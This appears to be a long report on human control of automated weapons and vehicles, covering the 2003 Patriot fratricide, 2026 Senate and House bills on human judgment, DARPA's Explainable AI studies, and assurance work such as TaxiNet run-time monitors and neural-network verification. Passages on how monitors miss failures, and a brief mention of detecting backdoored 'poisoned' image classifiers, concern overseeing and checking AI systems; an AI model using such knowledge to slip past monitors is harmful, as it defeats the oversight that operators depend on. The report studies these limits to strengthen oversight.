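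The second score matters because extra caution can weaken a defense. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of use. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added further checks on firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

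Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By then, air-defense systems had been required to have "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on the systems, and people claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. This is strong evidence against leaving such phrases undefined, although it comes mainly from one expert's long experience with one system.

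Patriot's automatic missile-defense mode appears to fit the directive's exemption from senior review. The exemption requires that operators be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is the closest the directive comes to a pass-fail standard for human control. But the definition only requires that the system be designed to make this possible. It does not require a trial to measure how often real crews succeed when they have no warning that an error is coming.

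### The Senate's attempt to define the phrase

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that is meant to make the phrase "appropriate human judgment" more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's main requirements, most of which are only partly testable.

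| Requirement | Testable as written? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Barely | How many systems one person may watch, and what that person must notice |
| Operators can intervene or terminate | Partly: testers can try the control | How fast it must work, and with how much warning |
| Fail-safes enable manual control | Mostly: testers can disable the automation and see whether manual control works | Whether a person can take over soon enough and well enough |
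| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | No | What counts as "adequate" |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | Yes for the data, doubtful for the logic | What counts as the "logic" of a learned component |
| The department keeps a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Yes: auditors can check that it exists and compare it with unit records | How to count incidents that nobody noticed |

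The 2003 Patriot would probably have met several of these requirements, since it had operators, displays, a semi-automatic mode and a way to abort. The requirements cover the equipment a person needs to exercise judgment, but a tester could confirm that a system meets most of them without observing a crew make a hard decision.

The incident repository may be the draft's most useful item. The close calls of 1991 remained anecdotes, and the Army did not change course after similar incidents in later tests. With a shared record, commanders could have seen a pattern before anyone died. The draft also puts the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

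The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require designs that let human operators "detect and avoid" unintended behavior as well as shut a system down. This is better than requiring only a shutdown control, because the Patriot crews found detection hardest. The bill also divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life or safety if they fail, and level 2 is for those that pose a moderate to high risk. Because these levels describe danger, they could help officials decide how much testing a weapon needs, but they do not specify what its operator must be able to do.

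The Coons-Reed bill also has a wider exemption than the directive. The directive exempts operator-supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review, but still holds them to its requirements for human judgment and testing. The bill would exempt them from its own judgment and testing requirements as well.

A separate House bill has a similar gap. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced in July 2026, would require commanders for five years to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A tester could easily check whether commanders had done so, and the Patriot crews lacked an independent source. But the bill exempts missile defense. It would also accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and a person who merely watches might count as providing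 oversight.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill in early June. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version to the full Senate on June 15, but a vote to begin considering it failed 50 to 46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). A new motion to take it up followed on July 27. In November, *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the separate spending bill, still cited the defense bill by its Senate number, which suggests that the defense bill had not become law. The 2023 directive was still the Pentagon's policy in July.

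## Effectiveness of explanations in the Explainable AI program

The Patriot crews of 2003 could see what their system had decided but had few ways to tell whether it was right. One possible remedy is to build machines that explain their decisions. DARPA funded research on this idea from 2017 to 2021 through its Explainable AI (XAI) program, and the research teams tested their explanations on thousands of people.

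### From explanation to control

Early AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so an engineer could print out the steps as an explanation. Neural networks and other learned systems perform better but don't produce steps that people can read. In its solicitation, DARPA said that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain, and it asked bidders to improve explanations without losing much accuracy.

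The Explainable AI program suggested three ways to make systems explainable. A team could redesign a neural network so that its internal features match things people recognize, such as wheels or handlebars. It could use a simpler kind of model that people can follow. Or it could treat a finished system as a black box, vary the inputs, and fit a simpler model to the outputs. The black-box method works with almost any system, but its explanations describe the simpler model, which may behave differently from the original system.

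DARPA wanted explanations for the people who use a system, such as intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous vehicles. Good explanations would let them "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. That phrase combines three claims:

1. An explanation gives the user a better mental model, meaning a better understanding of how the system works and what it will do next.
2. A user with a better mental model relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
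3. A user who relies on the system in this way has more control over the outcome.

Any of the three can fail even when the others succeed. The operator of the patrol drone might learn from its explanations that the drone mistakes wet roofs for the river it should follow. This improves the operator's mental model, but the operator might still trust the drone on a rainy night because it has flown well all week. An operator who distrusts the drone may still be too slow to stop it.

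The program tested the first claim most directly. Some teams also looked at the second, by measuring trust or decisions, but the third received much less attention. The psychology team's diagram of the process, as reproduced in Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, shows the same imbalance. It includes tests of the user's satisfaction, understanding and performance, but none of appropriate trust or appropriate use, which come at the end of the process.

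After the Explainable AI program ended, a synopsis in the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) repeated the program's premise that autonomous systems' inability to explain themselves will limit their effectiveness.

### Five measures of an explanation

At a briefing for bidders in August 2016, DARPA proposed five measures of how well an explanation works. The last column of the table applies each one to the patrol drone.

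| Measure | DARPA's example item | Version for the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | The user rates how clear the explanation is | The operator rates how clearly the drone explained a turn |
| Mental model | The user predicts what the system will do | The operator predicts what the drone will do in a strong wind |
| Task performance | The explanation improves the user's decisions | The operator halts more wrong turns with explanations than without |
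| Trust | The user shows "appropriate future use and trust" | The operator sends the drone only on routes it flies well |
| Correctability | The user identifies and corrects errors | The operator finds the map error behind the wrong turns and fixes it |

User satisfaction is the easiest to measure, since a tester only has to ask. It is also the measure least related to human control, because people can be pleased with an explanation that misleads them. Trust is harder to measure, because a tester has to know when the system was right and compare that with when the user relied on it.

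DARPA labeled correctability, the measure closest to human control, "extra credit". By 2019 the evaluators' table of measurement categories had no separate entry for it. The table did have a new entry for the "goodness" of an explanation, which experts can judge against a list of criteria without anyone using the system.

DARPA acknowledged in the solicitation that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was itself a research problem. It planned automatic checks that teams could run at any time; less frequent tests on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks; and annual experiments with harder tasks. Gunning, who managed the program, and Aha, who led its evaluation, later wrote that automatic measurement would be convenient but that testers had to judge explanations by how much they helped people.

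### Changes to the design

DARPA chose eleven technical teams, after telling bidders to expect about $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. Five teams worked only on analyzing data such as images and video, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both of these problem areas. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led a twelfth team, which studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

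The laboratory's plan for the first evaluations, in autumn 2018, compared four conditions:

- the new system with its explanations
- the same system with the explanations switched off
- the same system with only part of each explanation
- a standard system that could not explain itself

Comparing a team's system with and without its explanations shows what the explanations add. The standard system is a baseline for checking whether the team sacrificed accuracy to make its system explainable. A team that compared only its full system with the standard one could not tell whether people did better because of the explanations or because the underlying model was better.

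The evaluator was due to set common test problems in the second phase, but by then the teams were working on subjects as varied as StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and recordings of people cooking. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Applied AI Letters*) reports that DARPA dropped the common problems. The teams kept their own problems, so nobody could rank their methods against each other, which gave the evaluator less control over the choice of measures.

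The program added a system for scoring the quality of user studies, including their task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This was sensible because many teams came from machine learning and had to run experiments on people. But a team could get a high score for a good study even if its explanations didn't work.

The program also failed to produce a planned computational model of explanation, which was meant to predict how well an explanation would work, so developers still have to try each explanation on people. DARPA had scheduled yearly checks of the model's predictions against the teams' results. The psychology team instead supplied literature reviews, measures and a conceptual model. Its members also wrote about how to test people and AI together, including a paper on "minimum necessary rigor" listed in Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

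About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the program's manager at the time. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, worked through it alone, for instance on Mechanical Turk. Large samples make small effects easier to detect, but someone new to a system who does a short online task is very different from an analyst who has used it for a year.

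### Oregon State's comparison of four designs

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a study from Oregon State University, examined how well people with no training in AI could understand an agent that had learned a game by trial and error.

The researchers built their own game because people watching a busy commercial game often miss the decisions being studied. The agent controls a tank surrounded by forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. Each turn, it must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or a friendly object is damaged. After destroying a target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when it is destroyed. The agent had trained on 30,000 games.

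The study used two kinds of explanation. One was the saliency map, which highlights the objects that matter most to the agent. The researchers made these maps by changing one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and recording how much the agent's estimates changed. Objects that caused larger changes appear brighter on the map.

Reward bars show the points that the agent expects from each possible attack, now and later. The agent makes six separate predictions, for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. It then picks the attack with the highest total:

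*value of an attack = sum of its six predicted rewards*

Suppose the agent predicts that attacking a large fort will gain 120 points from damage to enemies and lose 30 from damage to friends, for a total of 90. If attacking a small fort would gain 70 and lose 5, for a total of 65, the agent attacks the large one. The bars show the user the gain and the loss separately, which a single total would not.

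The 124 participants came from many university departments, but the researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four designs: no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars, or both saliency maps and reward bars.

All participants worked through the same 14 decisions in about two hours. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw the agent's choice and whatever explanation their group received. To do well, they had to generalize from earlier explanations to new cases.

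At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers scored the answers mainly on four ideas, each worth 25 percent: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a substantial gap of about 23 points on a scale where a description with all four ideas earned 100, although scores varied widely within each group. Neither explanation alone produced a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

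The predictions were much less consistent. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best design changed from one decision to the next:

| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Four easy decisions | At least 75 percent of people with no explanation predicted correctly |
| Three decisions where extra information seemed to confuse people | The group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best |
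| Two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group beat random guessing, which would be right 25 percent of the time |
| A decision where an enemy tank threatened a friendly city | 77 percent predicted wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen reward bars |

People who saw reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the study, reports that people in the group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

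The agent also wrongly expected heavy penalties for hitting friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because in training it had sometimes picked targets at random and hit friends by accident. Only eight of the 124 participants showed signs of noticing this flaw, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars made it possible to find the flaw, but most people who saw them still missed it. This may be the most important result for human control, because a supervisor's main job is to catch a system's mistakes.

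The study supports the first claim in DARPA's chain, within limits. It did not test the other two, because participants could not overrule the agent and lost nothing by misjudging it. They also had eight minutes for most decisions, far more than the 10 seconds available to the drone's operator. An explanation takes time to read, so it slows the operator down unless it shortens the rest of the decision by more than that.

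### A procedure for using explanations

The Oregon State team came to think that people needed both better explanations and help using them. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe adapting the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help units learn from exercises. Before each decision, users write down what they think the AI should do. Afterward they record what it did, why, and what they would change.

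The study tested the review procedure on people who knew strategy games but had no AI background. They looked for flaws in the reasoning of an AI playing a version of StarCraft II. Two groups saw the same explanations, but only one followed the procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found a larger share of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

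Since the explanations were identical, the improvement came from the procedure. This result is better evidence for human control than the first study's, because finding flaws is part of a supervisor's job. It applies best to testing and training, where people have time to replay a decision, because someone supervising a live system can rarely fill in a questionnaire between decisions.

### The program's overall findings

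According to Turek's summary of the program's user studies, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse. Measures of effectiveness could also change over time, which is a problem for a program that relied heavily on short experiments.

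These lessons are more modest and more believable than the original premise. They fit the Oregon State results, in which explanations were unnecessary for easy decisions and a burden for some others. None of the lessons is about whether a user stopped or corrected a system in time.

Some projects came closer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears in the picture. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The explanation helped someone catch a dangerous fault before anyone relied on the system, which is a valuable form of control.

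Rutgers University and GE Healthcare gave radiologists examples to explain how an algorithm looked for pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This counts as a success by DARPA's mental-model measure, but a doctor who can predict the answer without knowing whether the patient has the condition cannot tell when to overrule the algorithm.

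Turek also reported that users trusted a self-driving car significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. The advice also made the car safer, so the extra trust may have been justified. But higher trust is generally a poor target, because a good explanation of an unreliable system should make people trust it less.

### Evidence from outside the program

Predicting what an AI will do is only a proxy for the decisions people have to make. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it is a good proxy. In the experiments, some people predicted an AI's judgment of the fat content of meals, while others judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Results on the first task did not predict results on the second, and people's ratings of trust and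 preference did not predict how well they performed.

Satisfaction and mental model, two of DARPA's five measures, have a serious limitation because neither shows that people will make better decisions. A program that wants to claim better decisions has to measure them directly. The two measures are still useful for other purposes. Satisfaction ratings can show developers that an explanation is confusing, and being able to predict a system is valuable in itself to someone deciding where to send a drone.

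Researchers who have tested whether explanations help people work with AI report mixed results at best. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

More recent studies deal with language models, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

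Making explanations interactive may not prevent overreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a display of explanations with a chat interface that let people ask questions about an AI's advice. People who used the chat interface understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on the AI too much. A chat interface powered by a language model made this overreliance worse. In this study, the first claim in DARPA's chain held but the second did not.

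These results seem to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difference probably depends on whether the explanation exposes the error. A saliency map that shows a classifier relying on the wrong part of a picture gives the user evidence of an error, as a contradiction or a bad source does. A fluent paragraph supporting a wrong answer hides the error. Fok and Weld (2024) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only if they help people check whether the AI is right, and that this is hard to check in many tasks.

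The Patriot case suggests how hard checking can be. An explanation of the false missile track in 2003 would probably have cited the track's speed and path, which the interference had produced. The explanation could have been clear and faithful to the system's reasoning without helping the crew see the mistake.

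## Assurance of systems with learned components

Assurance research gathers evidence, before and during a mission, that a system will behave safely, so that operators have less checking to do. Engineers have established methods for gathering this evidence for ordinary software, but a learned component has no written rules to check.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without a failure. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

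*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This "rule of three" is the source of the earlier figures for the drone's 100 wrong turns and the robot's 300 kilometers.

Suppose an airline wants an automatic taxiing system that leaves the runway less than once in a million trips. To show this, testers would need 3 million trips without a failure. One aircraft making 50 trips a day would take about 164 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. If engineers then retrained the system to fix the fault, testers would have to start the count again, because the retrained system would be a new one.

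The trips must also resemble real service, since 3 million trips on sunny mornings would provide little evidence about performance in fog. A simulator can run millions of trips cheaply, but the reliability of the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches a real airport.

Neema made the same point to bidders by citing a RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The estimate is so high partly because RAND asked how much driving would show that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, and detecting a small improvement takes far more data than setting an upper limit on the failure rate.

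### Proof and attack in the HACMS program

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, aimed to protect vehicles from hackers, who search for the rare inputs that make software misbehave. Random testing is unlikely to find those inputs before hackers do, so the teams used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software has a stated property for every possible input.

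The teams rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers had proved that its code matches its specification. seL4 keeps programs separate so that an intruder in one part of the computer cannot reach the flight controls.

DARPA then had a red team of professional hackers try to break in. Before the rebuild, they could take over the vehicles fairly easily. Afterward, they had six weeks with Little Bird and more access to its computers than a real attacker could expect, but could not take control of it.

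This test had all five parts of a test specification: a property (outsiders cannot take control), an observation (whether the red team takes control), a pass mark (no takeovers), conditions (six weeks with inside access) and a judge who did not build the system. The proof and the red team also complemented each other. A proof covers all possible attacks but depends on assumptions, such as hardware that works as described. The red team could try only some attacks, but it could look for places where those assumptions were false.

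Learned components do not fit this model well. Developers train a network to recognize runways because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like. Aviation standards also require developers to show that software does what its requirements call for and nothing else. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a talk from the aircraft-electronics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) explained that the usual checks fail because engineers cannot trace the contents of a network back to individual requirements or rely on the standard measure of whether they have tested every part of the code.

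### Assured Autonomy's four steps

Assured Autonomy, the program Neema managed, was based on the premise that engineers could not settle everything in advance. Its goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers and software keep updating a provisional design-time judgment as the vehicle and its surroundings change. The patrol drone can illustrate the four steps.

1. **Evidence at design time.** Engineers model the drone, prove what they can and use simulation to search for failures. They might prove that the drone never crosses the hospital boundary as long as its estimate of its own position is within five meters of the truth.
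2. **Conditional evidence.** The proof counts only while its condition holds. If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, the estimate may be accurate in clear air but not in fog.
3. **Run-time monitors.** Software checks the condition during the flight, for example by comparing the network's estimate with GPS. If the condition fails, the drone switches to a simpler and safer action, such as hovering, much as backup systems in some fighters take over from the pilot.
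4. **A dynamic assurance case.** An ordinary assurance case, of the kind that researchers now also write for language models, is a document that people update occasionally. A dynamic one includes calculations that run during the mission. When a monitor detects fog, the software lowers the stated confidence that the drone will avoid the hospital.

The weak point is a condition that fails without anyone noticing:

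*chance of undetected exposure = chance that the condition fails × chance that the monitor misses it*

If fog spoils the position estimate on one flight in 100 and the monitor misses one in 20 of those flights, then one flight in 2,000 goes ahead with no valid proof and no warning. A better proof would not change that number. The total risk also includes flights on which the monitor works but the safe action fails, perhaps because the drone's battery runs out while it hovers.

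### The program's targets

Neema's briefing listed illustrative targets for each of the program's four goals. "Dimensions" here are the quantities needed to describe a system's state, such as its position and speed.

| Goal | In 2017 | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable design-time assurance | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 complex ones |
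| Low monitoring overhead | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Scalable dynamic assurance | No figure | 10 pieces of conditional evidence | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fewer trials | 10,000–100,000 physical trials | One-tenth as many | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

The briefing used an autonomous ship as its example. In the first phase, the ship would avoid collisions in simulation, and by the third phase, a physical stand-in would follow an evading vessel.

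Most of these targets measure the tools rather than the vehicle's safety. A monitor could meet the target for computing power without ever giving a warning, and a thousand weak pieces of evidence would meet the third target as well as a thousand strong ones. There was no target for the share of dangerous situations a monitor should catch or for its false alarm rate.

The target for reducing trials bears most directly on the statistical problem. A thousandfold cut from 100,000 trials leaves 100. If all 100 succeed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the failure rate, compared with 0.003 percent for 100,000 successful trials. Proofs, simulations and monitors would have to supply the missing evidence, so the final claim would depend heavily on their assumptions.

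### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Boeing supplied one of the program's main test problems, an experimental system called TaxiNet that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the wing takes pictures of the ground ahead. A neural network uses them to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and the angle between its nose and the runway's direction. A conventional controller then calculates the steering from these estimates.

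In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the taxiing system in a flight simulator. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which training images it had used, so they did not know the network's weak points in advance.

The testers varied the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and direction. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Some runs began up to 8 meters off the centerline, so the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters of it and had to stay that close for the rest of the run to pass.

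The original network passed only 55 percent of about 4,000 runs. It did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed the one in use. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which surprised the testers because the images were bright and sharp. They noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those times. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the problem disappeared.

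They also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then passed every time, so the network was responsible for all the failures. Retraining helped a good deal:

| Version of the network | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
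| Retrained on conditions spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

These percentages apply to the testers' chosen mix of weather and starting positions, not to a real airport. Even so, once in 200 runs is far more often than once in a million trips. Fremont and colleagues called the remaining 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system. They also noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

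Retraining could also lower performance. When the testers trained an already retrained network further on extra images of the runway intersection, its pass rate fell from 82 to 73 percent.

### Monitors for the taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong, so it added monitors. Three estimated the aircraft's position independently, from GPS, from motion sensors and from conventional software that detects the painted centerline. Another checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. One software component selected the most reliable monitor at each moment, and another commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some needless stops.

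To test the arrangement, Cofer's team deliberately used a badly trained network. It had been trained only on morning images, and the team ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the simulated aircraft safe. This was a demonstration, and the team did not measure a success rate.

Collins generated two programs from formal specifications, one that chooses a monitor and one that issues commands, with proofs that both were correct. The formal guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway holds only if at least one monitor is accurate enough, the stored runway map is right, and the brakes perform as expected.

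Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built the part that updates confidence during operation. Their statistical model combined the network's estimates, the camera image, the aircraft's recent movement and a check for unusual images. From these it calculated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 meters of the centerline, at that moment and over the next two seconds. If the probability of being outside that limit reached 30 percent, the claim of safe taxiing no longer held, and the system could slow or stop the aircraft. Engineers set the threshold by judgment, balancing safety against stopping too often.

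The assurance model detected far more of the cases in which the aircraft was over the limit than the network's own estimates did. Under overcast skies at 12:15, with a network trained only in clear weather, the model detected 99 percent of these cases and the network's estimates 1 percent, but the model also raised false alarms in 20 percent of the safe cases. In clear weather at 11:45, the model detected 80 percent and the network 20 percent, and the model raised false alarms in 2 percent of the safe cases. Both results come from simulations at a constant speed.

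A monitor can check only conditions it has data on. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) used data from 500 simulated runs to train a monitor to predict TaxiNet's failures from the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The monitor correctly gave most of its alerts on clear afternoons, but the aircraft still left the runway where long black skid marks covered the centerline. A second monitor that also had data on skid marks switched to a safe controller in time.

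Fremont's team had earlier tried adding a tire mark to the runway and dropped it from their tests because its effect was negligible, but tire marks in another form were dangerous.

The safe controller was a simple program that imitated a pilot taking over manually, so the experiment did not measure whether a real pilot would respond to the alert in time.

*Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (DARPA, 2020) also describes a live exercise on a small aircraft. The software steered around an obstacle and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. The announcement gives no failure rates, and Neema said the technology needed more work before deployment.

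### What researchers proved about taxiing

In 2022, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that an aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network would stay on the runway. This was difficult because no equation describes every picture the aircraft's camera might take. They trained a second neural network to generate runway images for any given position and used it in place of the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes and extends this method.

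The proof divides the possible starting positions and directions into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, software calculates limits on every image the generator could produce, then on every estimate the network could make from those images, and then on where the aircraft could go next. The software repeats these calculations at each step. If the region the aircraft could reach never touches the runway's edge, the cell is safe. Because each step rounds the limits outward, a cell can remain unresolved even when the aircraft would be safe.

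This kind of guarantee covers every image the generator can produce, which testing could not do, but it rests on large simplifications. The aircraft taxis at a constant 5 meters per second with no disturbances. The images are grayscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, whereas the system that Asaadi and colleagues studied used 360 by 200 pixel color images. Above all, the guarantee assumes that the generator produces the images a real camera would.

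The teams also tested different properties. Fremont and colleagues required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, Asaadi and colleagues 2 meters, and Torfah and colleagues 2.5 meters. The proof allowed 10 meters, the distance to the runway's edge. Nobody can combine these results into one figure for the aircraft's safety.

Another approach works backward from the safety requirement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) left TaxiNet's network out of the proof and derived the condition its estimates must meet for the rest of the system to be safe. A run-time monitor can then check that condition. This avoids modeling the camera, but the monitor still needs a way to tell when the estimates are wrong.

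### Metrics in later programs

In its 2022 solicitation for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), DARPA identified two problems that Assured Autonomy had not solved. Engineers could find faults in a learned component but could repair them only by retraining, which might fail, as it did with the runway intersection. Also, a vehicle that kept switching to its backup might be safe but never complete its mission.

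ANSR combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, maps and physical laws. In its test mission, a drone explores a crowded city alone and reports who is friendly, hostile or neutral. DARPA asked the teams to identify the "assured region" in which their evidence holds and to make it cover as much of the mission as possible. This was an improvement on counting pieces of evidence because it shows where the evidence no longer applies.

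ANSR also brought back the red team, whose evaluators change the scene, for example by altering how vehicles move, and measure how much performance drops. The target is a loss below 5 percent. Maintaining performance when conditions change matters in the field, but the target has to be paired with a minimum level of performance, because a system whose accuracy fell from 60 to 58 percent would pass, while one that fell from 95 to 88 percent would fail despite being much more accurate both before and after the change.

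DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the solicitation for a program known as AIQ, moved further from vehicles, to generative AI such as language models. It seeks research on whether mathematics can predict what a model will be able to do. Teams work at three levels: single problems, classes of problems, and which model design suits a given class. DARPA argues that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that a model may answer differently when someone merely rewords a question.

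For single problems, the prediction must be within 5 percent of the test result. This metric measures how well the evaluator knows the model, which is useful to anyone deciding when to rely on it. A poor model can still score well if its failures are predictable. But the margin is far too wide for predicting rare failures. If a team predicts 99 percent accuracy and the test shows 95 percent, the prediction is within the margin even though the model fails five times as often as predicted.

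In AIQ, no organization may do both the mathematics and the evaluation. The software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had won a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now verify larger systems than they could during Assured Autonomy. Akinwande and colleagues analyzed a simulated car that uses a camera to brake for an obstacle. An earlier method left 38 percent of the starting distances and speeds unresolved. The new method resolved all 10,000 cells in a grid of these starting conditions, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in the other 3,464.

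Most of the crashes are unavoidable regardless of the network. Full braking decelerates the car at about 7.9 meters per second squared, so in roughly 32 percent of the starting conditions it is too close and too fast to stop in time. The proof is valuable because it separates those cases from the ones in which a better system could have stopped the car.

The analysis took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. For a color version of the problem, the method settled more than 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours. The guarantees apply to the image generator, which the researchers trained on simulated pictures, but no proof extends them to a real camera.

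In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine proof with statistical bounds on the risk of failure, accepting a weaker guarantee in return for efficiency. They tested the method in simulators and on a small physical car. Because part of the guarantee is a probability, it has some of the same limits as sampling.

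Even the meaning of a correct proof can be uncertain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a verification tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. Under the old rules, the judges could accept both one tool's proof that a network was safe and another tool's example of a failure within the rounding tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, such a failure no longer overturns a proof.

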